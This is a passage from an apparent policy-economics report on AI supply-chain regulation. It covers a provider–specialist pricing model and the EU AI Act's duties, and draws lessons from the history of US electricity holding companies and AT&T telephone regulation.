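Specialists often compete with one another while buying from the same laboratory. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, model one provider and two such firms, for example two makers of legal assistants. The provider sets one price for fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a customer's own data, and another for answering queries. Each specialist decides how much data to use, which determines the quality of its product, and then sets its price. Demand for the first specialist's product is

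d₁ = 1 − p₁ + q₁ − θₚ(p₁ − p₂) + θ_q(q₁ − q₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the specialists' prices and q₁ and q₂ their quality. A larger θₚ means that customers switch more readily to a cheaper product, and a larger θ_q means that they switch more readily to a better one. A regulator could raise θₚ by requiring companies to publish full prices, and θ_q by stopping them from exaggerating what their products can do.

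Specialists pay the provider's fees and the cost of preparing their data. The provider pays for the computing power used in fine-tuning, which a government could subsidise. The three policies divide the gains differently:

| Policy | Provider's profit | Specialists' profits | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| More price competition | Falls if quality competition is strong, otherwise rises | Can rise | Gain only if computing or data preparation is expensive |
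| More quality competition | Rises | Fall | Gain |
| Computing subsidy | Rises | Rise unless computing is expensive | Gain, but by more than the subsidy costs only if computing and data preparation are cheap and the subsidy is not too large |

Price competition can hurt the provider because specialists with thinner margins spend less on fine-tuning. Lower prices bring in more queries, but less fine-tuning makes the products worse. The provider may cut its fees in response, and the specialists can save more on those fees than they lose by charging customers less.

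When the two specialists compete on quality, each buys more fine-tuning to stay ahead of the other. Since they are identical, neither wins customers from the other, and the provider collects the extra fees. If a medical regulator published accuracy figures for every diagnostic program, patients would probably benefit, but the rule could therefore also move profit from the specialists to the provider without placing any duty on the provider.

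According to these results, price competition should help customers in healthcare and finance, where preparing data is expensive, while computing subsidies would probably not be worth their cost. The paper's policy advice for these two sectors is the opposite, which appears to be a mistake because it contradicts the mathematical results.

Qian and colleagues assume that both specialists stay in the market however low their profits fall. In practice, one might leave if competing on quality left it unable to cover its fixed costs, and the other would then have more power over customers. They also assume that the provider has no competitor. If the specialists could instead fine-tune an open-weight model on rented computers, the provider could not raise its fees much above the cost of doing so.

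### The division of duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates both ends of this supply chain. It is a horizontal law, but its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" uses in particular fields, including credit assessment and medical devices. It divides the main duties as follows, with the dates from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

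| Organisation | Main duties | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model, such as a frontier laboratory | Keep technical documents, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For the most capable models, also test for and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
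| Provider of a high-risk system, such as a maker of credit-scoring software | Manage risks, check data quality, keep records, design for human oversight, meet accuracy and security requirements and assess the system before selling it | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| Deployer of a high-risk system, such as a bank or hospital | Follow the instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs | The same dates as for the system's provider |

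According to the law firm Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*, laboratories have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the Act. An organisation can be both the provider and the deployer of a system, as when a bank builds and uses its own credit-scoring system. A start-up that turns a general chatbot into a tool for deciding who gets a loan becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though another company trained the model.

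The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for uses such as credit assessment, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the dates for the duties on laboratories.

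The amendments also affect competition between specialists. A company that has sold a high-risk system by the time the new duties begin can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A competitor that launches a similar product after that date has to comply in full. This favours existing firms, just as entry costs they have already paid do, although the advantage will be brief for AI products that change often.

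Some allowances for small companies now extend to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees. These include firms with around 500 employees, the size at which Trebbi and colleagues found the heaviest compliance burden in the United States. The European Parliament and Council also allowed the European Commission to limit the Act's requirements where product law already gives equal protection, which would reduce duplicate work for medical specialists.

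Another change may favour laboratories that sell their own products. The Commission's AI Office will be the only supervisor under the Act for many systems built by the same corporate group as their underlying model. An independent specialist that builds on a laboratory's model will answer to national authorities instead. Dealing with one office could be cheaper than dealing with several, but the exceptions for sectors with their own supervisors may remove much of this advantage where sector rules are strongest.

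The Act puts duties on both laboratories and specialists, so it most resembles the game with floors on both firms. In that game, however, both floors apply to the same kind of safety. Under the Act, the laboratories' duties mainly concern information and, for the most capable models, large-scale dangers such as serious cyberattacks. The Act does not require a laboratory to make its general model accurate at scoring loans or reading scans. Only the specialist faces a floor on accuracy in a particular sector, and in the theory a weak floor on the specialist alone can reduce safety and move profit to the provider.

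The laboratory's duty to share information makes this less likely, because a specialist that knows a model's weaknesses can compare suppliers before it commits to one. Moreover, until December 2027 the Act places duties on the laboratory but not on the maker of credit-scoring software, so for that product the Act is closer to the game with a floor on the provider alone. European device law, by contrast, already requires medical device makers to show that their products are safe.

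## The history of electricity regulation

From 1907, most American states protected a single electricity supplier in each area and had a commission set its prices. This was more direct than the regulation in the economic models above, where a rule adds a cost or sets a minimum level of safety and firms decide how to respond.

The first electric companies dealt with city governments. Their direct current lost voltage quickly with distance and copper wire was expensive, so a power station could serve only nearby customers. Companies also needed permission to run wires through public streets. Cities gave this permission in a franchise, a contract for a fixed number of years. Some cities gave franchises to several companies so that they would compete.

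Around 1900 the industry moved to alternating current. Transformers can raise its voltage for long-distance transmission and lower it again for use, so one large station could supply many towns. Lyon and Wilson (2012), in *Capture or contract?*, estimate that reaching the lowest unit cost in 1917 required an output of at least 200,000 megawatt-hours a year, enough for about 700,000 average customers. Few cities were that large, and a company that served many towns had to bargain with each of them. Some officials threatened to let in a competitor unless the company paid a bribe. Many states also allowed cities to set prices on their own once a contract expired, and a company could not move the station and wires it had already built.

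On 7 June 1898, Samuel Insull, president of Chicago Edison and of the electricity industry's trade association, told the association's annual convention that one company should have exclusive control of each territory. In return, public bodies should set its charges at "cost plus a reasonable profit" (*Sam Insull*, in the trade magazine Public Utilities Fortnightly, 2018). His main reason was the cost of capital. A power company has to raise a great deal of money before it sells anything, and Insull argued that "acute competition necessarily frightens the investor" (*1898’s Historic Speech*, Public Utilities Fortnightly).

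Insull also wanted as many kinds of customers as possible. The historian Harold Platt told PBS that the largest users in Chicago were the streetcar and elevated railway companies. Households used most of their electricity in the early evening and factories used most of theirs during the day, so a station that served both could sell more from the same generators. AI laboratories similarly spread their training costs across many kinds of customers.

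Massachusetts had regulated electric companies at state level since 1887, but the main wave began with Wisconsin and Georgia in 1907. Another 22 states followed between 1911 and 1915, and almost all states had commissions by about 1920. A company that served ten towns in one state now dealt with one regulator instead of ten. This is like making nearly all the compliance work in the earlier example common to every sector, which favours the broadest firm.

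### How rate-of-return regulation works

A commission sets the revenue that a company may collect in a year:

Revenue = operating cost + permitted rate of return × rate base

Operating cost covers fuel, wages, taxes and depreciation. The rate base is the value of the company's plant and equipment. Suppose operating cost is $6 million, the rate base is $50 million and the commission permits a return of 8 percent. The company may collect $6 million + 0.08 × $50 million = $10 million. If it sells 200 million kilowatt-hours, the price is 5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

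Suppose a new safety rule costs the company $500,000 a year. The commission raises the permitted revenue to $10.5 million and the price to 5.25 cents. In the entry model, a fixed compliance cost reduced the number of firms, but here customers pay the cost and there is only one firm to begin with.

The formula gives the company little reason to cut costs, because the commission will respond by lowering the price at its next review. It also gives the company a reason to exaggerate the value of its plant. If the company persuades the commission that the plant is worth $60 million, it may collect $10.8 million and charge 5.4 cents for the same electricity.

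### The dispute over who gained

Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether regulation benefited customers or companies. In 1962 George Stigler and Claire Friedland compared states with and without regulatory commissions and found no significant difference in electricity prices. Friedland later found that they had understated the effect on prices by a factor of about ten, though the corrected result was only marginally significant.

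Jarrell (1978), in *Demand for state regulation of the electric utility industry*, pointed out that city governments still regulated prices where there was no state commission, so Stigler and Friedland had compared two kinds of regulation. Jarrell instead compared states by when they had adopted commissions. States that adopted them before 1917 had lower prices and more competition beforehand. Afterwards, their electric companies' profits rose and their prices fell more slowly than prices elsewhere. (Electricity was becoming cheaper everywhere. In 1993 dollars, a kilowatt-hour cost $4 in 1892 and 60 cents in 1930.) Jarrell concluded that companies had sought commissions to escape competition, a case of regulatory capture.

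But prices could also have been too low before state regulation. If cities had been forcing companies to sell at a loss, investors would have stopped paying for new power stations, and higher prices might have been necessary to bring them back. Insull had argued something close to this. *The Market for Capital and the Origins of State Regulation* (Hausman and Neufeld, 2002) tested the argument with data on individual companies' bonds from 1910 to 1919, and found that state regulation reduced the cost of borrowing only slightly. For the company in the example above, even half a percentage point off the cost of capital would lower the price only from 5 cents to about 4.9. The paper also found higher output in the regulated states, which is hard to reconcile with a simple monopoly explanation.

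Groups other than utilities also had something to gain from state regulation. *The Adoption of State Electricity Regulation* (Knittel, 2006) uses a hazard model to estimate how a state's characteristics affected its chance of creating a commission in a given year if it did not already have one. States acted sooner if they were short of generating capacity, were wealthier, had fewer homes with electricity, or had a lot of industry or coal mining. Knittel takes this as a sign that states were responding partly to residential customers and to the failings of city regulation. His results concern why states adopted commissions, so they do not show whether the commissions led to more power stations.

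Lyon and Wilson therefore looked at how much generating capacity companies built. A protected monopolist that raises its price sells less electricity and needs fewer generators, whereas a company that trusts its regulator to treat it fairly should build more. They used industry censuses taken every five years from 1902 to 1937 to measure how fast private generating capacity grew in each state, allowing for urban growth, manufacturing and existing capacity.

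In a simple comparison, Lyon and Wilson found that state regulation had almost no effect on growth. Once they allowed for lasting differences between states, they estimated that it reduced growth by 46 percentage points over five years, compared with average growth of 120 percent in states without it. That estimate was significant only at the 10 percent level, but the reduction was larger and statistically clearer where cities were growing quickly. They calculated that the average regulated state would have had 75 percent more capacity in 1937 without state regulation. The figure is 195 percent for California and 2 percent for New Hampshire.

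The California figure looks too large to take literally. Few states lacked a commission after 1920, so the comparison for later years depends on a few cases. Lyon and Wilson also found that output grew more slowly under state regulation, which conflicts with Hausman and Neufeld's findings. Jarrell's results and the construction data make it more likely than not that the companies gained at their customers' expense, but how much they gained is very uncertain.

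### Holding companies beyond the states' reach

State commissions regulated the operating companies, which ran the power stations and wires. By the 1920s, most operating companies belonged to holding companies, which own enough voting shares in other firms to control them. According to Kent's *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935* (1993), 19 holding companies controlled 90 percent of operating companies by 1930. Their size let them share engineers among many towns, standardise equipment, borrow more cheaply and replace small stations with large ones.

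Holding companies could also control large systems with very little money. Kent gives the example of three utilities worth $30 million in total. Bonds and non-voting shares provide three-quarters of their finance, so a holding company can buy all the voting shares for $7.5 million. If each holding company raises its money in the same proportions, a second can buy control of the first for about $1.9 million, a third can buy control of the second for about $469,000, and a fourth can control the whole $30 million with about $117,000.

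Bondholders and holders of non-voting shares receive fixed payments, so the company at the top takes any gain or loss in the utilities' value. If that value rises 5 percent, the company gains $1.5 million, nearly 13 times its investment, while a 0.4 percent fall would wipe the investment out.

Holding companies could also get around the limit on returns. They sold engineering, construction and management services to their own utilities, sometimes at a profit of more than 300 percent. If the utility in the earlier example pays its parent $1 million for services that cost the parent $400,000 to provide, the fee counts as an operating cost, so customers pay it. The utility still reports a return of 8 percent, but the group earns 9.2 percent.

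States could do little about this. In 1927 the US Supreme Court ruled that a state could not regulate wholesale electricity sales across its border. The commissions also had far less money and expertise than the holding companies. Insull's Middle West Utilities once supplied 5,300 communities in 30 states. It collapsed in April 1932, one of 53 holding companies that went bankrupt between 1929 and 1936, mainly because of excessive debt.

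In 1929–32, 16 holding company systems generated 76.4 percent of the electricity from private power stations, and three of them generated 44.5 percent, according to *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies*, a 1995 staff report from the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the three largest were equal in size to one another, and so were the other 13, the national HHI was only about 740. That would count as unconcentrated today, although most households had only one possible supplier.

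### The break-up under the 1935 Act

Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act in August 1935, after a seven-year federal investigation and despite fierce opposition from the industry. Holding companies that operated mainly within one state could get an exemption, since that state could regulate them. The others had to register with the SEC, which could reorganise them under section 11, known as the "death sentence".

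In general, a registered company could keep only one connected system, in one region. It could have no more than two layers of holding companies above its utilities, and it had to sell businesses that were not closely related to supplying power or gas. It could no longer borrow from its own utilities, and it had to provide services to them at cost. The industry brought 58 cases against the Act, but in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the requirement to form a single system. The SEC had more than 200 people working on the reorganisations at their peak in the 1940s, and it had largely finished by 1952.

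*The Force of the Public Utility Holding Act Has Been Greatly Reduced* (Staats, 1977), a report to Congress by the head of the federal audit office, gives figures on concentration before and after the Act. In 1932, 13 holding groups controlled three-quarters of the private industry. In 1975, the 11 electric holding companies still under full SEC regulation had about 20 percent of the private market. Comparing the two overstates the fall in concentration, because the 1975 figure leaves out exempt companies, many of which were just as large.

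The holding companies regulated under the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 became fewer, and each controlled fewer companies. In June 1941 the registered holding companies formed 53 systems containing 1,457 companies, about 27 each, according to *1941 Securities and Exchange Commission* (2013), an online transcription of an account from the period. In 1975 the 14 companies still under regulation, including three gas companies, had 142 subsidiaries, about 10 each. Congress repealed the Act in 2005, which allowed holding companies to buy utilities outside their own regions again, subject to merger review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Repeal of the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935* (2006).

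### Suppliers, territories and appliance makers

The break-up did not give households a choice of supplier. Each territory had one electric company before 1935 and one afterwards, an HHI of 10,000 in both cases. The SEC reduced the holding companies' financial and political power by dividing ownership of the territories among more companies, but those companies served different customers and so did not compete on price.

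Makers of motors, lamps and refrigerators stayed outside utility regulation. The Act defined an electric utility as a company with facilities to generate, transmit or distribute electricity for sale. A new manufacturer of washing machines needed no franchise, no commission set its prices, and it could sell in any territory with a suitable electricity supply. Holding companies also sold appliances, because each appliance increased the demand for electricity, but their monopoly covered only the wires. This matches the first outcome in the table at the start, with a protected general provider upstream and many independent firms downstream.

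However, states regulated electric utilities, not the industries that used their electricity. A hospital did not need a medical regulator's approval for its electricity supply. The case is therefore better evidence about licensing AI laboratories or controlling their prices than about medical or financial rules on AI products.

### Comparison with AI

Insull's example supports the suspicion that a leading firm may ask for regulation because it expects to gain. But he asked for protection from competitors, and that protection, rather than the cost of complying with rules, gave utilities their local monopolies. A licence that any capable laboratory could obtain would give much weaker protection. A closer equivalent would be a national health service that approved one model and prohibited hospitals from using any other.

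The holding companies' service fees are relevant wherever a regulator controls the price of an AI product. If a public insurer paid for diagnostic software at cost plus a fixed margin, a laboratory that owned the software company could raise what it charged the company for access to the model, passing the charge on to the insurer. The insurer would then have to examine the laboratory's costs too, just as Congress eventually had the SEC examine those of holding companies. This problem matters less under rules that set only safety or record-keeping duties and leave prices to the market.

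The comparison between electricity and AI is weakest on costs. A second electric company would have to run its own wires down every street to reach the same homes, whereas a second AI laboratory can reach the same hospital through its existing internet connection. The hospital can also run an open-weight model on its own computers. A laboratory has no territory that a state could protect, as states did for utilities.

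Holding companies split up after the 1935 Act because Congress had given the SEC the power to make them, not because compliance had become too expensive. A later structural order also divided AT&T. The 1935 Act is therefore not evidence that ordinary regulation fragments an industry. In AI, the equivalent would be an order requiring a laboratory to sell its medical software business. The duties in the EU AI Act and ordinary medical approvals do not require such a sale.

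The protection of local monopolies also lasted longer than some of the reasons for it. In the 1970s very large power stations began to lose their cost advantage over smaller ones. Utilities still controlled the wires, however, so in 1978 Congress had to require them to buy electricity from certain small producers. If legislators gave one or two AI laboratories exclusive rights because nobody else could build a good enough model, those rights could outlast the laboratories' technical lead. Their lead over open models is only a few months, while the states' system of exclusive territories lasted for most of a century.

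## The history of telephone regulation

Unlike the electric holding companies, which owned many separate local monopolies, AT&T came close to owning a national one, and it also made the telephones. Over about seventy years, American officials helped it build that position, confined it to telephony, opened its network to other firms and finally broke it up. We can therefore compare opposite kinds of rules applied to the same general provider.

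### The Kingsbury Commitment

Alexander Graham Bell's patents began to expire in 1893, and within about ten years more than 3,000 other companies had entered local telephone markets. AT&T had 95 percent of the market in 1894 but only 49 percent by 1907, according to Pai (2013), in *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai at TechFreedom’s Forum*. Its return on investment fell from 46 percent to 8 percent. (Pai was then a member of the Federal Communications Commission, or FCC, which regulates telephone companies.)

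Theodore Vail, who became AT&T's president in 1907, responded by buying competitors. The Justice Department brought an antitrust case, and on 19 December 1913 Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice president, offered three concessions in a letter to the Attorney General. According to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*, AT&T would sell its stake of about 30 percent in Western Union, the main telegraph company. It would also let independent telephone companies connect to its long-distance lines, and would not buy competing companies if the Interstate Commerce Commission, then the federal telephone regulator, objected.

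Local competition still ended, because AT&T and the independents exchanged territories until each had its own towns. As Pai points out, this preserved the companies but not the competition between them. An independent that connected to AT&T's long-distance lines also had to use them wherever it could, so a rival long-distance network would have had few customers.

Officials then loosened the limit on AT&T's purchases, as History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted* recounts. In 1917 they allowed AT&T to buy competitors if it sold an equal number of telephone stations to other independents. In 1921 Congress passed the Willis-Graham Act, which let telephone companies merge with regulators' approval, and the Interstate Commerce Commission approved 271 of the 274 acquisitions it considered up to 1934. From 1914 to 1920 AT&T bought about 27,000 more stations a year than it sold, and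 from 1921 to 1934 it bought about 69,000 more a year than it sold.

Pai calls the Commitment a case of regulatory capture. Based on these figures, the 1921 Act seems to have helped AT&T more than the Commitment did. Some consolidation would probably have happened without either, because a telephone is more useful the more people it can reach. The Commitment did not require competing local exchanges to connect to each other, so a shop in a town with two systems needed two telephones to reach customers on both.

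### Regulated monopoly under the 1934 Act

The Communications Act of 1934 created the FCC to regulate calls between states, while state commissions kept control of calls within them. The Act requires telephone companies to charge reasonable prices and forbids unreasonable discrimination between customers. It also requires a company to get the FCC's permission before building a new interstate line, which made entry harder. Regulators limited AT&T's rate of return, much as they did for electric utilities.

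Telephone companies filed their prices and conditions with the regulator in a tariff, which then bound their customers. AT&T's tariff prohibited customers from attaching any device that the telephone company had not supplied, and the company could cut off anyone who disobeyed. The Arizona Court of Appeals (1982) later explained that the local telephone company in Arizona had to supply all the equipment its customers needed, and that nobody else was allowed to supply it.

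AT&T's operating companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing subsidiary. By 1956 AT&T controlled 98 percent of long-distance facilities and 85 percent of local ones. Its monopoly had extended from the network to equipment, with Western Electric making over 90 percent of the country's telephone equipment. AT&T had written the ban on attachments itself, but the ban had legal force because AT&T was a regulated company.

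### The 1956 consent decree

In January 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric and to split Western Electric into three competing companies. The Defense Department opposed this because it relied on Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research subsidiary, for military work. In 1954 AT&T offered to license its patents instead. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces.

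The decree barred AT&T from any business other than regulated telecommunications. AT&T also had to license all its existing patents free of charge and its later patents at reasonable royalties. The free licences covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all unexpired American patents. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse did not receive the free licences because they already exchanged patents with AT&T. AT&T kept Western Electric, and AT&T's operating companies could continue to buy only from Western Electric.

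*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measures how much other inventors used the free patents by counting the later patents that cited them. It compares 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 patents from other companies, matched by year, technical class and number of citations up to 1949. The two groups gained citations at the same rate from 1949 to 1954. From 1955, when companies could already have expected the settlement, other firms began to cite the Bell patents more.

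Between 1955 and 1960 other companies cited each Bell patent an average of 0.135 times a year. The controls imply that the figure would otherwise have been 0.115, so the increase was 17 percent, or one extra citation a year for every 50 patents. About 70 percent of the increase came from individual inventors and small companies that had started patenting within the previous ten years. Citations by this group rose by 32 percent, while citations by larger and older companies rose by 6 percent, which could be chance.

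Almost all the extra citations came from outside telecommunications, although 42 percent of the licensed patents were most likely to be useful in making telephone equipment. Free patents did little for new telephone manufacturers, because AT&T's operating companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other manufacturers' equipment. AT&T did not sell cars or measuring instruments, so it could not shut inventors out of those markets. The published version of the study (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) also finds a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications.

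Electronics was advancing quickly in the 1950s, so inventors might have turned to Bell's patents even without the decree. To check this, Watzinger and colleagues looked at the three excluded companies and a fourth, ITT, that already shared patents with AT&T. If a technical advance had made Bell's patents more useful to everyone, these companies should have cited them more, but they did not. Large companies that did get free licences hardly increased their citations either, though, so this test is fairly weak. The comparison with patents from the same technical classes is better evidence.

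Antitrust pressure led AT&T to license some of its technology before the decree. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, studied the transistor, which Bell Laboratories invented in 1947. In 1952, while the lawsuit was pending, AT&T began selling standard licences for a $25,000 advance payment and taught other firms' engineers how to make transistors. More than 30 companies bought a licence after one nine-day course. Patents that built on the transistor then increased sharply, and a later cut in royalties had no further effect.

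AT&T's managers apparently did not want to draw attention to their market power, while its engineers hoped to learn from other firms' improvements. The lawsuit therefore probably deserves part of the credit that historians of the semiconductor industry give to AT&T's liberal licensing, and the decree deserves less.

The ban on other businesses kept AT&T out of the computer industry. Its researchers wrote the Unix operating system in 1969, but AT&T could not build a software business around it and licensed it cheaply to universities. The decree had much less effect on AT&T's telephone markets. In 1974 the company still had over 85 percent of local and long-distance service and 82 percent of telephone equipment.

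### Carterfone and the registration of equipment

Customers first won the right to attach something to a telephone in 1956, when a federal court ruled that AT&T could not ban the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece for privacy. AT&T rewrote its tariff but continued to prohibit devices that connected the network to other equipment. The FCC let the new tariff take effect and for years cited that prohibition when people asked about attachments.

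The Carterfone connected telephone calls to two-way radios. An operator placed the telephone handset in a cradle, and the device switched on the radio transmitter whenever the caller spoke. Thomas Carter's company had sold about 3,500 of them by 1966, although AT&T had warned customers that its tariff prohibited their use. Carter brought an antitrust suit, and the court referred the tariff question to the FCC.

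AT&T argued that it could not be responsible for the network unless it controlled every part, and that outside manufacturers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. In *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (Johnson, 1968), the FCC found that AT&T had not shown that it needed to ban harmless devices to run the network. The company could still ban harmful devices and set reasonable technical standards, and if it improved the network, manufacturers would have to adapt. The FCC struck down the whole ban, not only its application to the Carterfone.

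From January 1969, AT&T's new tariff let customers connect other firms' equipment, but only through a protective device that the telephone company supplied. *AT&T and Computer Inquiry I 1969*, from History of Computer Communications, describes dozens of start-ups that still saw a chance to sell modems, which send computer data over telephone lines. The FCC noted that the tariff also reserved the ordinary dial telephone for the telephone company.

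In 1975 the FCC adopted registration rules that made the protective device unnecessary. The rules limited, among other things, the voltage and signal strength that equipment could put on the line. A manufacturer tested a sample, filed the results and received a registration number. Customers could then plug that model into a standard socket anywhere in the country. After court challenges, the rules covered ordinary telephones by the late 1970s.

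To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose a protective device costs the customer $5 a month and a modem lasts five years. A customer who buys the modem from a competitor instead of AT&T pays an extra $300. If registration costs the manufacturer $20,000 and it sells 10,000 modems, the cost is $2 per modem. Registration is a fixed compliance cost, which in the entry model reduces the number of firms. But here it replaced a much larger cost that fell only on entrants, and AT&T no longer decided which products could connect.

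### The Computer Inquiries

By the mid-1960s businesses were using telephone lines to reach distant computers, and the FCC had to decide which of the resulting services to regulate. It opened the first of three Computer Inquiries in 1966. According to History of Computer Communications, 55 corporations sent the FCC many complaints, which repeatedly said that the ban on attachments was too strict and that AT&T had designed its prices for voice calls. Technical change had therefore created demand for access before the FCC decided the Carterfone case.

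Cannon, in *The legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's computer inquiries*, traces the three stages. In the first, the FCC told telephone companies to keep data processing in a separate business. It was often hard to say where communication ended and processing began, so in the second inquiry the FCC drew a new line:

- A *basic* service carries the customer's information without changing it. An ordinary call is an example. The FCC continued to regulate these services.
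- An *enhanced* service does something more, such as storing a message or letting the customer search a database. The FCC left these services largely unregulated.

Under the second inquiry's rules, which took effect in 1980, AT&T could sell enhanced services, such as voicemail, only through a separate company. That company had to buy telephone lines on the same terms as its competitors. In the third inquiry, from 1985, the FCC began to replace this requirement with rules on accounting and equal connection.

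Online services such as CompuServe did not need their own wires or a telephone licence, and by the late 1990s several thousand companies in the United States sold dial-up internet access. The FCC's contribution to this is hard to measure because cheap modems and personal computers also mattered, and researchers have no matched control group. The nearest comparison is cable television. Cable companies generally did not have to share their lines with other internet providers, and most sold broadband only under their own or an affiliate's name. But cable also used a different technology, which made sharing harder.

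### The 1984 divestiture

In 1974 the Justice Department sued AT&T again, largely over conduct the 1956 decree had failed to stop. It accused the operating companies of refusing to connect competitors' equipment and long-distance services, and of steering their purchases to Western Electric. William Baxter, who ran the case from 1981, believed regulation itself gave AT&T a reason to monopolise other markets. If a regulator holds down the profit on local calls, the owner of the local network can earn more by shutting out competitors in markets with looser regulation.

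In January 1982, AT&T agreed to a break-up, which took effect on 1 January 1984. Seven new regional companies took over the local networks. They had to give every long-distance company equal access, and they could not make equipment or sell long-distance service. AT&T kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and most of Bell Laboratories. It also gained the right to enter the computer industry, which may have been one of its reasons to settle.

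The regional companies no longer had any reason to favour Western Electric. Its share of their equipment purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986 (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022, *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*). The number of companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987.

Watzinger and Schnitzer compared patents in technologies where Bell had been active with patents in closely related technologies where it had not. After the announcement of Bell's break-up, American inventors filed 19 percent more patents a year in Bell's fields than expected from patenting in the related technologies (95 percent confidence interval: 7 to 31 percent). AT&T and the regional companies filed about 24 percent fewer patents relative to a weighted combination of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, but produced more of the most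 heavily cited patents. Additional patents from other firms more than offset the decline.

Software patents and the FCC's new rules on data services arrived at about the same time as the break-up, so either could have caused the rise. When Watzinger and Schnitzer left out software and data patents, the increase was still 16 percent. It was also largest in the technologies most central to telephony. Free patents had produced no measurable increase in telecommunications after 1956, but the break-up did, most likely because manufacturers now had customers who were free to buy from them.

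Long-distance service also helps separate the effect of the rules from that of technology. MCI used microwave towers, which were much cheaper than laying cable across the country, and in 1971 the FCC ordered AT&T to connect MCI's calls. AT&T still had about 90 percent of long-distance revenue in 1984. MCI's customers often had to dial a long code before each call. Equal access let them choose MCI once and dial normally, and AT&T's share fell to about half by 1995. Microwave made entry affordable, but AT&T's large loss of share came only after access improved. New fibre-optic networks also helped AT&T's competitors in those years, so equal access does not explain the whole decline.

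The divestiture divided the markets next to the local telephone monopoly. Like the break-up of the electric holding companies, it did not give households a choice of local network, because in most places a single company still owned the wires.

### The 1996 Telecommunications Act

In 1996, Congress tried to open the local telephone monopolies to competition. The Telecommunications Act required the established local companies to connect their networks with new competitors' networks, to sell those competitors service at a wholesale discount, and to rent them individual parts of the network, such as the wire to a customer's home. In return, the regional companies could enter the long-distance market in their own territories once the FCC decided they had opened their local networks.

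An entrant's profit now depended heavily on prices that regulators set. Suppose the retail price of a line is $30 a month. If the wholesale discount is 20 percent, the entrant pays $24 and has $6 left to cover billing, advertising and other costs. If regulators instead let it rent all the parts of a line for $18, it has $12 left. An entrant that could survive on $12 but not on $6 would have to leave the market if regulators withdrew the cheaper option.

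Entry was rapid at first. By the FCC's count, new local carriers had 8.2 million lines at the end of 1999, about 4 percent of the total, and 32.9 million at the end of 2004, or 18.5 percent. Only about a quarter of their lines in 2004 ran over wires they owned. The retail market had become less concentrated, but most of the new carriers still depended on the established company's network.

Many entrants failed. ICG, NorthPoint, Winstar, Teligent, Rhythms, Covad, McLeodUSA and XO all filed for bankruptcy between November 2000 and June 2002. They had borrowed heavily to build networks before they had enough customers, and after the stock market fell in 2000 they could not easily borrow more. They also accused the established companies of delaying connections. The crash also hurt internet companies unrelated to the Act, so these bankruptcies are not clear evidence against access rules.

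The end of cheap rental is easier to link to regulation. In 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the FCC rules that let entrants rent complete lines cheaply, and the FCC soon phased out the arrangement. AT&T, which had entered the local market largely by renting lines, stopped seeking new residential customers that July.

The regional companies were meanwhile merging. SBC, formerly Southwestern Bell, bought Pacific Telesis in 1997 and Ameritech in 1999. Bell Atlantic bought NYNEX in 1997 and became Verizon when it merged with GTE, another large local company, in 2000. Qwest bought US West the same year, which reduced the seven companies to four. In 2005 SBC bought AT&T and took its name, and in 2006 Verizon completed its purchase of MCI. The new AT&T then bought BellSouth. That left three companies, and AT&T had combined four of the original seven.

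The Act ended the 1982 decree's limits on the regional companies' business, which gave them more reason to buy long-distance companies. But antitrust officials and the FCC still had to approve the mergers. As with electricity after 2005, owners recombined companies once the structural limits were gone.

Customers eventually got alternatives to the local telephone company, mostly from other technologies. Pai said in 2013 that few households used the forms of competition the 1996 Act had created. By then 42 million Americans subscribed to internet calling services, and more than a third of households had only mobile phones. Cable and mobile companies had their own connections to customers, so they did not have to rent wires from the telephone company, which could dispute the price.

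### Confinement, access and licensing

These rules fall into three groups with different effects on concentration.

| Kind of rule | Examples | The network itself | Neighbouring markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing the provider | Merger approvals under the 1921 Act, permits for new lines under the 1934 Act | Helped AT&T build and keep its monopoly | AT&T extended its monopoly to equipment |
| Keeping the provider out of other markets | The 1956 decree, limits on the regional companies after 1984 | Little change | Kept AT&T out of computing and gave equipment makers independent buyers |
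| Guaranteeing access | Carterfone and registration, the Computer Inquiries, equal access, the 1996 Act | Little change before 1996, then entry that mostly did not last | More makers of equipment, online services and long-distance companies |

Access rules worked better for firms selling something that used the network than for firms trying to replace the local telephone company. A modem maker needed only a socket and a published standard, while a new local carrier depended on its main competitor to rent it the most important part of its product every month. Current competition inquiries into cloud companies involve a similar problem.

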